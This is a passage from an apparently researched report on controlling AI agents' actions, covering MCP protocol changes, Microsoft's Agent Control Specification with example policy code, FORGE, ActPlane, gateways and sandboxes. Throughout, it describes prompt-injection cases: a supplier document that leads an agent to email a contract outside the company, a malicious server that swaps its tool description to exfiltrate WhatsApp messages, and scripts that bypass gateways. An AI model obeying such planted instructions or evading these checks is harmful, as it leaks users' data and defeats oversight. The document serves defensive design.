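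The Agent Name Service, a separate proposal modelled on the internet's Domain Name System, would let agents register names backed by certificates. With either approach, the mail server could reliably identify the office agent as the caller, but someone would still have to write the rule that this agent may email only colleagues.

### What the July release handed over

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a smaller protocol, without the handshake that used to open each connection or the session identifier a server could then issue to keep track of the client. Each request is now independent of earlier ones, so any machine in a pool can answer it. A server that needs to keep something between calls, such as a shopping basket or an open browser, issues its own identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument.

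The release removed the protocol-level session, which an attacker could hijack. Each server's author must now ensure that knowing a basket's identifier is not enough to open it. The specification recommends checking the caller's authorization on every call, but this guidance is explicitly non-binding. Akamai credits the release with eliminating session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers, but warns that it leaves developers to build critical security boundaries themselves. Both points seem right, because the release lets a good author write a safer server than before but also gives a careless one more to get wrong.

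The release also deprecates three features, which will keep working for at least twelve months. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, gave reasons for each ahead of the release:

- **Roots** let a client tell a server which directories it should work in. Jaiswal argued that it tied both sides to assumptions about file systems that don't suit remote servers. Developers should pass file paths as arguments or set them in the server's configuration.
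- **Sampling** let a server ask the client's model to generate text. This complicated the trust between the two sides, and servers should now call a model provider directly.
- **Logging** carried messages from server to client. It duplicated better tools, so developers should write to the standard error stream or use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for records of what software does.

Losing Roots matters most to those who had counted it as a control. The Coalition for Secure AI's draft of January 2026 listed support for Roots among its mitigations, but six months later the maintainers advised new projects not to adopt it. A company that had followed the draft would need to notice the change and find a replacement. Roots was a weaker control than its inclusion in the draft suggests. IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026) points out that it was advisory and never confined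 a server to particular locations. A server could ignore it and read any file the operating system allowed.

Companies may lose a more useful control with Sampling, which routed the server's requests to a model through the client, where the company could inspect them. A server that calls a model provider directly can send it the contents of Maria's contract without the request passing through the client. To prevent that, the company would have to restrict the server's network access.

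The end of protocol-level Logging is a smaller loss, because those messages were the server's own record of its work and a dishonest operator could leave anything out. The protocol still recommends that clients log tool calls. The July release also documents how to pass trace identifiers in MCP messages, so that records kept by different programs can refer to the same call.

### What the NSA found

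The NSA's guidance came out two months before this release and refers to the November 2025 revision. The agency found that MCP let implementers decide whether to tie a session to an identity. Many implementations omitted authentication, and those that included it often failed to distinguish between permissions such as reading and deleting.

In one of its examples, users gave the GitHub server blanket access to act on their behalf. The tools could reach both private and public repositories, so a malicious or compromised tool could read private material and publish it. Users had approved this access, but the approval was far too broad.

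Approvals can also go out of date. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation. After its second use, it switched to one with hidden instructions, which led the client to hand over WhatsApp messages without anyone breaking into the trusted server. The current specification still lets the list of tools change over time and only recommends change notices, so a client has to compare the descriptions itself to catch such a switch.

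The agency found that many implementations kept no audit logs or recorded only minimal operational data. It gives no counts for any of these findings, so "many" could mean a third of servers or nearly all.

To address these problems, the NSA calls for changes ranging from the protocol's design and the behaviour of agents to long-term monitoring. It says companies should not treat the problems as isolated ones to be "patched at the interface or endpoint level". The WhatsApp case supports this, because a check on the trusted server alone would have found a valid client making valid requests. But adopters can follow most of the agency's recommendations using ordinary tools, such as proxies and sandboxes, so it evidently did not expect them to wait for a better protocol.

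The July release addresses part of the criticism. The NSA had objected that servers could send requests to clients, reversing the usual pattern. A server can now request something only in reply to a client's call. The findings on access, approval and logging still largely apply, because those controls remain optional or recommended.

Two scans give some idea of the scale. Forkast, a news site, reports that the security company Trend Micro found 492 MCP servers on open networks without authentication or encryption, through which anyone could reach 1,402 tools. Because this is a count rather than a rate, it doesn't show how common the mistake is. BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 servers and judged 36.7% of them, or over 2,500, potentially vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, including machines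 inside a company. A scanner's finding does not prove that an attack would succeed. The two scans also measured different problems, since a server could require a valid token and still have the flaw BlueRock looked for.

### Proposals to put checks into the protocol

Some large users want MCP to handle checks as well as calls. A session at the MCP Dev Summit (2026) in April, which drew on experience at the financial data company Bloomberg, argued that companies were each building their own proxies between agents and data, so every client had to work with every proxy. The proposed remedy, SEP-1763, would add "interceptors" to MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* lists people from Bloomberg, Saxo Bank and the retailer Nordstrom as leads for the work.

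An interceptor would be either a validator, which inspects a message and returns pass or fail, or a mutator, which rewrites the message, for example to remove a phone number. Before a message leaves, mutators run first and validators check the result. The order is reversed for incoming messages. The company could write the email rule as a single validator and run it inside the agent's process, in a helper program beside it or on a remote server. Clients in every framework would find and call it the same way.

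The proposal is still a draft. It began as an issue in November 2025. That issue closed on 22 April 2026 and a revised text replaced it, according to *ADR-005* (2026) from MCP Hangar, a project that makes software for inspecting MCP traffic. The revised text was still open on 1 May. The working group's charter still lists SEP-1763 as a draft, and the changes in the July release do not include interceptors.

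If the maintainers accept the draft, developers will have one interface to implement instead of many. But when a client has to call the validator, the rule works only if the client does so every time, just as a framework hook depends on the framework. A proxy that all traffic must pass through avoids this problem. The draft also contains a `failOpen` setting, so if the validator crashes, one company's standard interceptors could let requests through while another's block them. WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) reports that some people who already run similar systems consider blocking requests the only acceptable default.

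They also disagree about when to block a tool. Some would hide a forbidden tool from the model, since an attacker cannot easily persuade a model to use something it does not know exists. Others prefer to check each call, because permission may depend on the arguments. For the office agent, hiding works only if the server has separate tools for emailing colleagues and outsiders. If there is a single `send_email` tool, the system has to check the address when the model makes the call.

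Other proposals deal with tampering. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a digest for every tool so that clients could notice a change. A digest that covered the tool's description would expose the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it would have to cover the code as well to expose the extra line in postmark-mcp. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adding signed messages and verified agent identities in a layer around MCP, without changing the core protocol. The NSA had also recommended signing messages. A signature would show that the mail server received exactly what the client sent, but not what the server did next.

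### A small core or mandatory controls

The best argument for a small core is that the protocol serves very different users. A weather lookup on a student's laptop does not need a bank's approval process, and if the specification required one, many developers would ignore it or use something else. Protocol rules are also slow to change. Under the new policy, a feature that turns out to be a mistake stays for at least twelve months after it is deprecated, whereas a company can correct a rule in its own gateway the same day.

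However, developers often leave out optional controls. The exposed servers and the NSA's findings suggest this, and few developers who publish a server in an evening will read a page of recommendations first. But the token checks were mandatory for anyone supporting authorization, and WorkOS found that developers widely omitted those too. Making more controls mandatory will not do much unless something fails to work when a developer ignores them.

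This favours mandatory rules for things that the other party can check. The maintainers could, for instance, require web-based servers that change data or send messages to demand a valid token, and require clients to refuse servers that don't. Scanners could find violations from outside, and a server that broke the rule would stop working with compliant clients. Deciding which tools change data or send messages would be harder, because servers label their own tools. A mandatory rule would work poorly for consent, because a server cannot check what the user was shown. It would also work poorly for the rule about colleagues, because the protocol does not identify who works for the company.

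## Portable policy specifications that work across frameworks

MCP has no way to distinguish a colleague from a supplier, so the company has to write the email rule somewhere else, and it would like to write it only once. A policy specification is a middle course in which each framework keeps its own hooks, but the specification defines when they run, what information they pass on and what the answer means. The company writes its rules for the specification, then needs an adapter for each framework, with code to translate between that framework's hooks and the shared format. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, introduced in June 2026, works this way.

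### From a hook to a verdict

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* splits the work between a host and a runtime. The host is the application around the agent, including the adapter. It interrupts the agent's loop, sends the runtime a description of the situation, called a snapshot, and carries out the runtime's decision. The runtime, written in Rust, only makes decisions. It keeps no state between them, so every snapshot has to be complete.

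The host can ask for a decision at eight points. The checks in the last column are examples for the office agent.

| Point | When the host asks | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the session begins | Does the agent have an approved configuration? |
| `input` | Before the agent starts on a request | May this employee use the agent? |
| `pre_model_call` | Before each call to the model | Would confidential text go to an outside model provider? |
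| `post_model_call` | After the model answers, before the host acts | Does the answer contain a password? |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Is the recipient a colleague? |
| `post_tool_call` | Before a tool's result goes back to the model | Does the file contain instructions aimed at the agent? |
| `output` | Before the user gets the final answer | Does the answer reveal private data? |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Is the session's log complete? |

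Only `pre_tool_call` can stop an email to a particular address. A decision there takes six steps:

1. The host pauses the tool call and sends the snapshot.
2. The runtime consults the manifest, a file that lists the rules, the tools and the points at which each rule applies. It uses the manifest to pick out the value to check, here the email's arguments, and puts it in a standard format.
3. If the manifest asks for further evidence, the runtime gets it from a classifier, a language model or an outside service.
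4. A policy engine applies the rule. It can be Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine whose rule language is Rego, or Cedar, a similar system.
5. The runtime turns the engine's answer into a verdict.
6. The host runs the tool, blocks it or asks a person.

Microsoft describes the runtime as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs, including the evidence from step 3, always produce the same verdict. If a language model is used to classify whether an email sounds confidential, it may classify the same text differently on different runs, and the verdict will change with it. A rule about an email domain doesn't have this problem.

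The June version has four verdicts (allow, warn, deny and escalate) and also lets a host redact text. The copy of the specification in Microsoft's toolkit replaces the redactions with a fifth verdict, "transform", which gives the host a rewritten value to use. A company with rules that redact text would therefore have to edit them to move between the two versions. For escalation, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* requires the host to send the action to an approval system, or to refuse it if none is available.

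The runtime fails closed. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* has readers break a manifest on purpose by telling the runtime to look for the tool's name in a place that doesn't exist. The runtime denies the call and returns a reason code reserved for its own errors, so a security team can tell these errors from emails that the policy forbids.

### The email rule in two programming languages

A manifest for the office agent could look like this:

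```yaml
agent_control_specification_version: "0.3.1-beta"
tools:
  read_file: {type: Tool, id: read_file}
  send_email: {type: Tool, id: send_email, clearance: internal}
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    tool_name_from: $.tool_call.name
    policy_target: $.tool_call.args
    policy: {id: colleagues_only}
policies:
  colleagues_only:
    type: rego
    query: data.office_agent.verdict
    bundle: ./policy
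```

It tells the runtime to apply one rule, `colleagues_only`, before every tool call, and where in the snapshot to find the tool's name and arguments. The rule itself goes in a separate Rego file:

```rego
package office_agent

import rego.v1

default verdict := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "not_permitted"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if input.tool.name == "read_file"

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
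  input.tool.name == "send_email"
  object.keys(input.policy_target.value) == {"to", "subject", "body"}
  regex.match(`^[^@,;\s]+@example\.com$`, input.policy_target.value.to)
}
```

The policy denies calls by default. It allows the agent to read files, and to send an email if the call has exactly three arguments and the recipient is a single company address. A call with a `cc` field fails the argument check, and a recipient string with two addresses fails the address pattern.

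Suppose a supplier's document contains hidden instructions, and the model asks to send the contract to `sales@supplier.example`. Leaving out the rest of the snapshot, the policy engine receives this:

```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "tool": {"name": "send_email", "clearance": "internal"},
  "policy_target": {
    "path": "$.tool_call.args",
    "value": {
      "to": "sales@supplier.example",
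      "subject": "Draft contract",
      "body": "The full text is below."
    }
  }
}
```

Neither "allow" rule matches, so the verdict is deny, and the host does not run `send_email`. If the address were Maria's, the second rule would match and the host would send the message.

Microsoft ran a similar rule from a Python program and a Node.js program, using the same manifest and snapshot, and both returned deny. This is useful for a company with agents in both languages. It is weaker evidence that the specification is clear enough for others to implement, because both programs load the same Rust runtime and rule. A better test would be for another company to write a runtime from the text alone and compare its verdicts with Microsoft's.

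The runtime also cannot make up for a badly written rule. The rule in Microsoft's tutorial allows everything by default and denies only addresses that end in `@example.net`, which stands in for the outside world. That is fine for a demonstration, but a team that copied the rule and substituted one competitor's domain would let the agent email everyone else. The rule would also allow an email whose recipients are given as a list. Rego's function for testing the end of a string gives no result when it receives a list, so under Rego's normal settings the denial would not apply and the default would allow the email. The runtime would not fail closed, because no error would have occurred. With a default of deny, the same mistake would block the email, and somebody would probably complain and get the rule fixed.

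### What a company saves

A company with 20 policies and five frameworks needs 100 implementations if its developers write every policy separately for each framework. With a shared specification, they write 20 policies and five adapters, or 25 pieces in all. Adding a sixth framework then takes one more adapter instead of 20 more implementations.

An adapter is harder to write than a rule, though. If each adapter takes *a* times as much work as one implementation of a policy, the shared approach takes 20 + 5*a* units of work for 20 policies and five frameworks, compared with 100 for separate implementations. It saves work as long as *a* is below 16. For two policies and two frameworks, the totals are 2 + 2*a* and 4, so the company saves work only if an adapter is easier to write than a rule. A small team with one framework should probably just use that framework's hooks.

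Large companies may do better than calculated, because Microsoft and others already supply adapters. But a company still has to test each adapter, which may connect to as many as eight points. It may also have to test some policies separately on each framework, because the specification standardises the format around a tool's arguments but not the arguments themselves. For example, one team's email tool might call the recipient `to` and another's `recipient`. The rule above would block every email from the second tool until somebody added the name `recipient`.

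### What still depends on the framework

Microsoft presents its specification as independent of the framework. That is true of the rules, but enforcement depends on the framework's adapter, which must request a verdict, supply the right facts and apply the verdict.

The OpenAI Agents SDK's tool guardrails do not cover its built-in shell. If an adapter relied only on those guardrails, the runtime would never receive a snapshot of an email sent from the shell. Failing closed would not help, because the runtime can deny only the calls that the adapter reports to it.

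Errors from wrong or missing facts are harder to notice. When the agent opens the draft contract, the host should store the label "confidential" and include it in every later snapshot that the document could affect. A rule can then compare this label with the clearance of the tool about to run. If the adapter loses the label when one agent hands its work to another, the runtime receives a valid snapshot with an empty list of labels. A rule that blocks only confidential data will allow the email, and the log will contain a normal decision.

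The adapter must also handle every verdict. Strands Agents, another framework, has an integration with Microsoft's wider toolkit that can deny, allow or "steer" a call. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes steering as redirecting the agent with guidance instead of blocking it. None of the specification's verdicts is quite equivalent. An adapter between the two would also need a rule for "escalate", for example, and guidance to the model would be a poor substitute for a person's approval.

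Microsoft's conformance tests can detect errors in the policy decision, but if an adapter builds the wrong snapshot, the decision would be consistent but based on incorrect facts. In May 2026 Microsoft also published a contract for framework adapters, listed in its *Releases*, which at least gives adapter developers a common text to test against.

### The Agent Governance Toolkit

The specification is one module of the much broader Agent Governance Toolkit, whose test of prompt-only rules came up earlier. In April 2026 the toolkit consisted of seven packages in five programming languages, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions and inspects what tools return. It gives each agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which falls when the agent breaks a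 rule. It has four privilege levels, a switch for stopping agents, and logs in which each entry depends on the one before, so later changes can be detected.

The toolkit still judged calls one at a time, and Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* shows why that mattered. In its example, the rules allow an agent to read a database and to post on Slack, so the agent can read the customer list and post it in a public channel without either call breaking a rule. Microsoft suggested searching outgoing text for patterns such as personal data, or limiting the number of calls. Pattern searches might catch a list of phone numbers but would probably miss a paraphrase of a contract.

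In May, version 3.5.0 added limits that apply across all the agents in a workflow, such as a cap on their combined number of calls. It also added a process in which agents declare what they intend to do, get approval and then have their actions compared with the plan. This process comes closer to addressing the problem than the limits do, because a cap of ten emails an hour would still allow the one email that contains the contract.

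The same list of limitations describes a failure that can happen without an attack. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any policy files, the toolkit allows every action, and the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies any action the rules do not permit. Because the toolkit does deny actions when a check hits an error, a company could truthfully describe it as failing closed and still run an agent with no rules.

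Version 4.1.0 of the toolkit came out on 9 June 2026, and the specification is meant to become the policy layer of version 5.0. The specification's Python package, Microsoft's *agt-policies*, had an alpha version number, and its .NET package, Microsoft's *AgentControlSpecification 0.3.1-beta.1*, was still in beta in August. Microsoft warns that the programming interface and the manifest format may change before general release, so a company that adopts the specification now may still have to rewrite its rules.

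IBM, KPMG and the network security company Aviatrix tried the specification in a private preview and praised it on Microsoft's site. Their statements don't include the number of agents involved, the number of calls blocked or a comparison with what they used before. Aviatrix added that a shared standard is "only as strong as the layer that enforces it" and recommended its own firewall as that layer.

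### A rival with the same initials

Six days before Microsoft's announcement, a group led by the security company Zenity launched the Agent Control Standard, also abbreviated ACS. It too defines hooks that check an action against outside rules before it happens. Business Wire's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* lists hooks for storing a memory, running code, starting a sub-agent and moving from planning to execution. Microsoft's eight points include none of these by name, though a host could treat some of them as tool calls.

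The verdicts differ as well. At launch, the standard had three: allow, deny and modify. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), written for the security company Pillar, a founding contributor to the standard, lists five: permit, deny, modify, ask and defer. Fogel also explains that a simple deployment can implement a small mandatory core and add optional parts later, such as a live inventory of the agent's components. The standard has since joined the security foundation OWASP. Its aim, like Microsoft's, is to make controls portable across frameworks (OWASP, *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*).

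In *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Montenegro (2026) takes the two launches as a sign that no single standard will win. Montenegro argues that companies shared MCP because a common message format didn't weaken their competitive position. Control over which actions an agent may take, however, helps keep customers on a platform, so cloud companies have a reason to keep their own systems. Montenegro thinks regulation could change this, and suggests watching whether the big frameworks build in support. As of June 2026, LangGraph, AutoGen and the Claude Agent SDK had not built in support for the Zenity-led standard.

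Two beta specifications launched a week apart are weak evidence of a permanent split. Developers could merge them or write a converter, which would be simple for the email rule because "deny" means the same in both. Microsoft was also working on more than one format. In May it contributed a schema for tool limits and approvals to Agent Spec, a separate standard in an Oracle repository. Montenegro's point about incentives still seems right for parts such as agent registries and audit logs, which companies sell, but it is less convincing for hooks, which most frameworks already provide for free.

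Montenegro also raises an objection that would remain even if everyone agreed on one format. The employee authorised the goal of sending Maria the draft contract, and the agent chose the actions. Nobody recorded whether opening the supplier's file or writing to a second colleague was part of what the employee wanted. A policy engine can verify that the second colleague has a company address, but it has no record of the employee's wishes to compare with the agent's request.

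### Rules that follow the data

For rules about history, the specification relies on the host to have kept that history. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a system called FORGE that keeps it. FORGE records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with links from everything that may have influenced it. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language developed for databases. A rule against emailing confidential material to outsiders could look like this, where `:-` means "if":

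```
Confidential(e) :- ReadsContract(e).
Confidential(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Confidential(f).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Confidential(a).
```

The first line marks the step in which the agent reads the contract. The second marks anything that depends on a marked step, directly or indirectly. If one agent reads the contract and writes notes, and another turns the notes into an email to a supplier, the mark passes to the notes and then to the email, so the third line blocks the email. A rule that checked each call separately would allow every call in this sequence.

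When an agent proposes an action, FORGE holds it until the graph includes everything that led up to it. This avoids the problem with Claude Code's transcript file, which can lag behind the agent. FORGE then applies the rules, and a denial overrides any permission. The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses the monitor. Like Microsoft's specification, FORGE needs code for each framework it supports.

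In a small test, an agent had to summarise a document that contained instructions to leak top-secret files. With a prompt forbidding leaks, the agent leaked the files in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked none in five trials of each of three configurations, and it still completed every harmless task. A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in tool results. Palumbo and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times for each configuration. In the results below, all the agents also had AgentDojo's own defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

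| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the allowed tools from the user's request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, blocking important actions after any untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, checking where each action and its arguments came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

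The last row is the most useful for a company. Checking each action's origin stopped nearly as many attacks as the blunt rule and let the agent finish almost twice as many tasks. But the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was still 21 percentage points lower than with no added protection. An office agent that fails one extra task in five will annoy people, and some will look for a way to switch the check off. The simple tool filter let the agent finish more tasks but let through about three times as many attacks. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so both the attack rates and the drop in completed tasks could be quite different with a current model.

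The trade-offs also depend on the task. On simulated customer-service calls, where FORGE enforced an airline's booking rules, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. When FORGE refused an action, it returned an explanation, and the agent could correct itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The checks themselves were fast, with a median time of less than a millisecond when 32 agents ran at once, but agents that had to retry after a refusal took longer overall.

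FORGE enforces whatever rules it has, including bad ones. Palumbo and colleagues used a language model to translate written policies into Datalog, and they warn that the model may omit a condition or add one that isn't in the policy. Someone who understands both the policy and the code has to check the translation.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a more general account of the same idea. They define a policy as a function

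*p* = π(agent, path, action, state)

where the path is everything the agent has done so far, the action is what it proposes to do next, and the state covers facts about the whole organisation. The result, *p*, is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The colleagues-only rule is a simple case that ignores the path: *p* is 1 for an outside address and 0 for a company one. A rule about the contract needs the path.

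The state matters when several agents are involved. In one of their examples, a bank separates an agent that advises clients from one that trades. The adviser reads about a pending deal, then asks the trader for help. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they may carry information across the barrier between them. A check that follows only one agent would miss this, and so would a shared specification whose snapshots came from one agent's host.

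Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper offers a way to describe the problem but no evidence that any system solves it. They also leave open how to calibrate the probabilities. If a policy returns 0.3 for an email, the company needs to know whether about three in ten emails with that score are violations before it can choose a sensible threshold.

### Making permission portable

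Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport, the system behind the contest described earlier, makes permissions portable by attaching them to the agent instead of the application. A registry issues each agent a signed file, its passport, that lists what the agent may do and within what limits, such as which domains it may contact or how much it may spend. Twenty-one separate policy packs, including one for sending messages, set the rules for each kind of action.

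Before a tool runs, the software checks that the passport is active and covers this kind of action, finds the matching policy pack, and tests the call against the pack's rules. If the pack is missing, the software denies the call. Every decision produces a signed record. In 1,000 measurements, the median check took 53 milliseconds, much longer than FORGE's but still short compared with a typical model call.

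A passport could carry the office agent's email rule from LangChain to CrewAI unchanged, as long as both frameworks call the hook. It is less suited to the contract rule because the system evaluates actions, not their content. The design also allows an "escalate" verdict, but the reference code did not yet implement it, so a company that needs a person's approval would have to build that part. Some limits, like Microsoft's snapshots, raise the question of where the data comes from. One example passport caps spending at $25,000 a day, which can't be checked from a single payment. Something has to supply the day's total, and the cap won't work reliably if that total is wrong.

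All these systems check an action before it runs, which leaves a gap between the check and the action. After the check approves an email to Maria, a faulty hook could change the address, or a retry could send the message twice. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu et al., 2026) proposes a set of rules for this gap, called EBL-Core.

Under EBL-Core, the checker must receive the final action with every argument filled in. It compares the action with a record of what the user asked for, which partly answers Montenegro's objection, although the record may itself misstate what the user meant. It then applies a root policy and an operational policy. The operational policy can add requirements but cannot remove any, so a department could tighten the company's email rule but not relax it. If the action passes, the system can issue a single-use grant for that exact action. The program that carries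 out the action redeems the grant, which would not cover a changed address or a second attempt.

The reference code covers bank transfers, not email. It gave the specified result on 34 fixed test cases and 15 checks of changed or expired grants. When Wu and colleagues had 32 processes try to redeem the same grant at once, exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials. This is good evidence that the code handles that race correctly on one machine with the grants kept in memory. A company running agents in several data centres would need to show the same for a shared database, which is a harder problem.

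Wu and colleagues state that their rules do not ensure that every action goes through the check. If the office agent still holds an ordinary password for the mail service, it can send the contract without a grant. To prevent this, the mail service would have to refuse any message that arrives without a grant.

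## Gateways, sandboxes and operating-system controls

The simplest way to stop the office agent from using an ordinary mail password is to keep the password out of its reach. Anthropic applies this idea to its own products, reasoning that credentials that never enter the agent's sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected route (quoted in Willison, 2026).

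These controls work outside the framework and do not depend on it. Besides gateways, they include sandboxes, which limit the files and network addresses an agent can reach, and operating-system monitors, which track every process it starts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that by May 2026 Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access the company would have rejected a year earlier. Better models and safeguards had made a failure less likely, but the damage a single failure could do kept growing.

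### The email at a gateway

In the earlier example, a supplier's document tricks the model into sending the draft contract to `sales@supplier.example`. If the agent sends mail through MCP, a gateway can compare the recipient's domain in the `tools/call` message with the company's and, when they don't match, return an error before the call reaches the mail server.

In *WriteGuard*, Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe a layer of this type that the network company Cloudflare built for its own agents. Cloudflare connects its internal MCP servers through a single portal, which grew from 13 servers in April to 27. The servers were read-only at first. Before letting agents make changes, the company wanted a central control, because controls in the client varied between agent programs and employees could turn them off.

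WriteGuard gives each tool one of four risk tiers, from "read only" to "critical". Cloudflare lets its agents read and comment on proposed code changes but has disabled the merge tool, because merging usually starts a deployment. If an agent calls that tool, WriteGuard records the attempt and blocks the call before the tool's code runs.

The published example for email puts the sending tool in the "contained write" tier and leaves it enabled. Those settings have no field for the recipient, so they would let the agent email both Maria and the supplier. The company would have to split the tool in two, which an MCP server's author can do, and disable the one that emails outsiders.

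WriteGuard also adds a label to the body of the email to show that an agent wrote it, because an agent's mail otherwise looks the same as the employee's. It adds the label after the call has left the agent, so a compromised agent can't omit it. A filter at the mail service could then refuse labelled messages to outside addresses. The audit record is less dependable. WriteGuard sends it separately so that the agent doesn't have to wait, so an action could succeed even if its record got lost. Cloudflare is using a private beta to find out what delivery guarantees customers need.

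### Routes around the gateway

The supplier's document might instead lead the model to send the contract by running a short script in the agent's shell, which would bypass an MCP gateway. A sandbox can block this route without any email-specific rules. If the sandbox permits connections only to the model provider and the gateway, the script cannot reach a mail service directly. The agent has to send email through the gateway, which can apply the rule.

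How well the arrangement works depends on which routes the company leaves open. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic favours fixed limits on files, network and execution over relying only on permission prompts or the model's own safeguards. It has still had to revise its designs after failures at trust boundaries and along outgoing paths it had permitted. A list of approved network addresses would not have stopped the malicious postmark-mcp package, because its blind copy went to the same email service as the genuine message.

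An operating-system monitor can be more selective, because it can follow data from one process to another. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, built one that runs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When a process reads a file that matches a rule, ActPlane attaches a label to the process. The label passes to files that the process writes and to other processes it starts. A rule for the contract could look roughly like this:

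```
source CONTRACT = file "/work/contracts/**"
rule contract-stays-here:
  block connect "*" if CONTRACT
  because "Contracts may not leave this machine"
```

If the script reads the contract and then tries to open a connection, the kernel blocks the connection and the agent receives the reason in the last line. The same happens if the script hands the work to another program.

However, the agent has to read the contract to send it to Maria. If the agent's own process reads the file, the rule cuts the agent off from its model provider, and it can't continue. The company could exempt the provider and the mail service, but the kernel would then allow an email to the supplier as well as one to Maria, because both begin with a connection to the same mail service.

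| | Framework hook | Gateway | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Available | Missing, unless the client passes it on | Missing |
| A `send_email` call to the supplier | Has the tool, recipient and text; can refuse the call | Has the tool, recipient and text; can refuse the call | Has a connection to the mail service; can refuse all mail or none |
| A script that sends the contract | Has the command that starts it, if the hook covers the shell; can refuse that command | Has nothing, unless a sandbox forces the traffic through it | Has the processes, files and connections; can stop any of them |
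| A blind copy that the mail server adds | Has nothing to stop | Has nothing to stop, if it sits in front of the server | Has a permitted connection, if the server runs on a monitored machine |
| Confidential text copied through several files | Has whatever the application recorded | Has only what appears in tool calls | Has the chain of files and processes; can stop the last step |

Controls at lower layers are harder for an agent to avoid, but they have less information about what an action is for. A company that wants to enforce both the colleagues-only rule and the rule against leaking contracts therefore needs controls from at least two of these columns.

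### How much the kernel adds

Before building ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues extracted 2,116 statements from the instruction files that developers give their agents in 64 popular software projects, and classed 1,361 as policies. A computer could check 83% of these policies against commands, files or network connections. But nearly three-quarters of the checkable policies were incomplete without knowledge of the project or the task. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" can't become a kernel rule until somebody supplies the command that runs the tests.

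With ActPlane, the company loads its rules before the agent starts. The agent can then add rules for itself but cannot remove or weaken the company's, so a hijacked agent could at worst decline to restrict itself further.

To compare ActPlane with other methods, the researchers chose 38 rules and had a coding agent produce five recorded runs for each, 190 in all. Two runs per rule obeyed it, though some came close to breaking it. The other three broke it, one through a direct tool call, one through a script and one through an action hidden behind a harmless-looking command. The agent under test then took over for up to five more steps, and a language model judged the outcome. A violation counted as resolved only if the system caught it and the agent then complied.

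| System | How it checks | Violations resolved, of 114 | Obedient runs wrongly stopped, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | A language model judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Tool patterns | Fixed text patterns match tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | Labels follow data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | The kernel refuses without giving a reason | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | The kernel refuses and gives a reason | 86 | 18 |

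ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives. It caught 77% of them, while the three methods that work on tool calls caught between 34% and 40%. This difference depends heavily on which runs were chosen, because two-thirds of the violations took an indirect route and the systems did about equally well on direct tool calls. A company whose agents rarely run scripts can expect a smaller benefit.

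The two ActPlane rows differ for another reason. Both versions caught about the same number of violations, but agents complied after 98% of the refusals that came with a reason and only 31% of those without one. An operating system normally returns an error code with no explanation, and an agent that receives one may try something else. For a security team, though, a blocked leak is a success even if the agent never completes its task properly, so the ratio of 3.2 overstates what the explanations add to security.

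ActPlane slowed programs only slightly. With 32 rules loaded, it added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent workload and 6.5% to the time to compile the Linux kernel, a much heavier test. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. None of the rules fired during these measurements. An agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, which takes seconds per turn, so a few extra microseconds on each file operation hardly matter.

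A separate test, closer to the office agent, used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that call for something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or tampering with financial records. Without protection, the agent acted unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of those (74%), using rules that a model had written from the task description alone. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the unprotected agent had handled safely. The unsafe actions it missed included sending harmful messages, writing harmful text inside files and making changes within another service, which the kernel checks could not detect.

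### Running a command on trial

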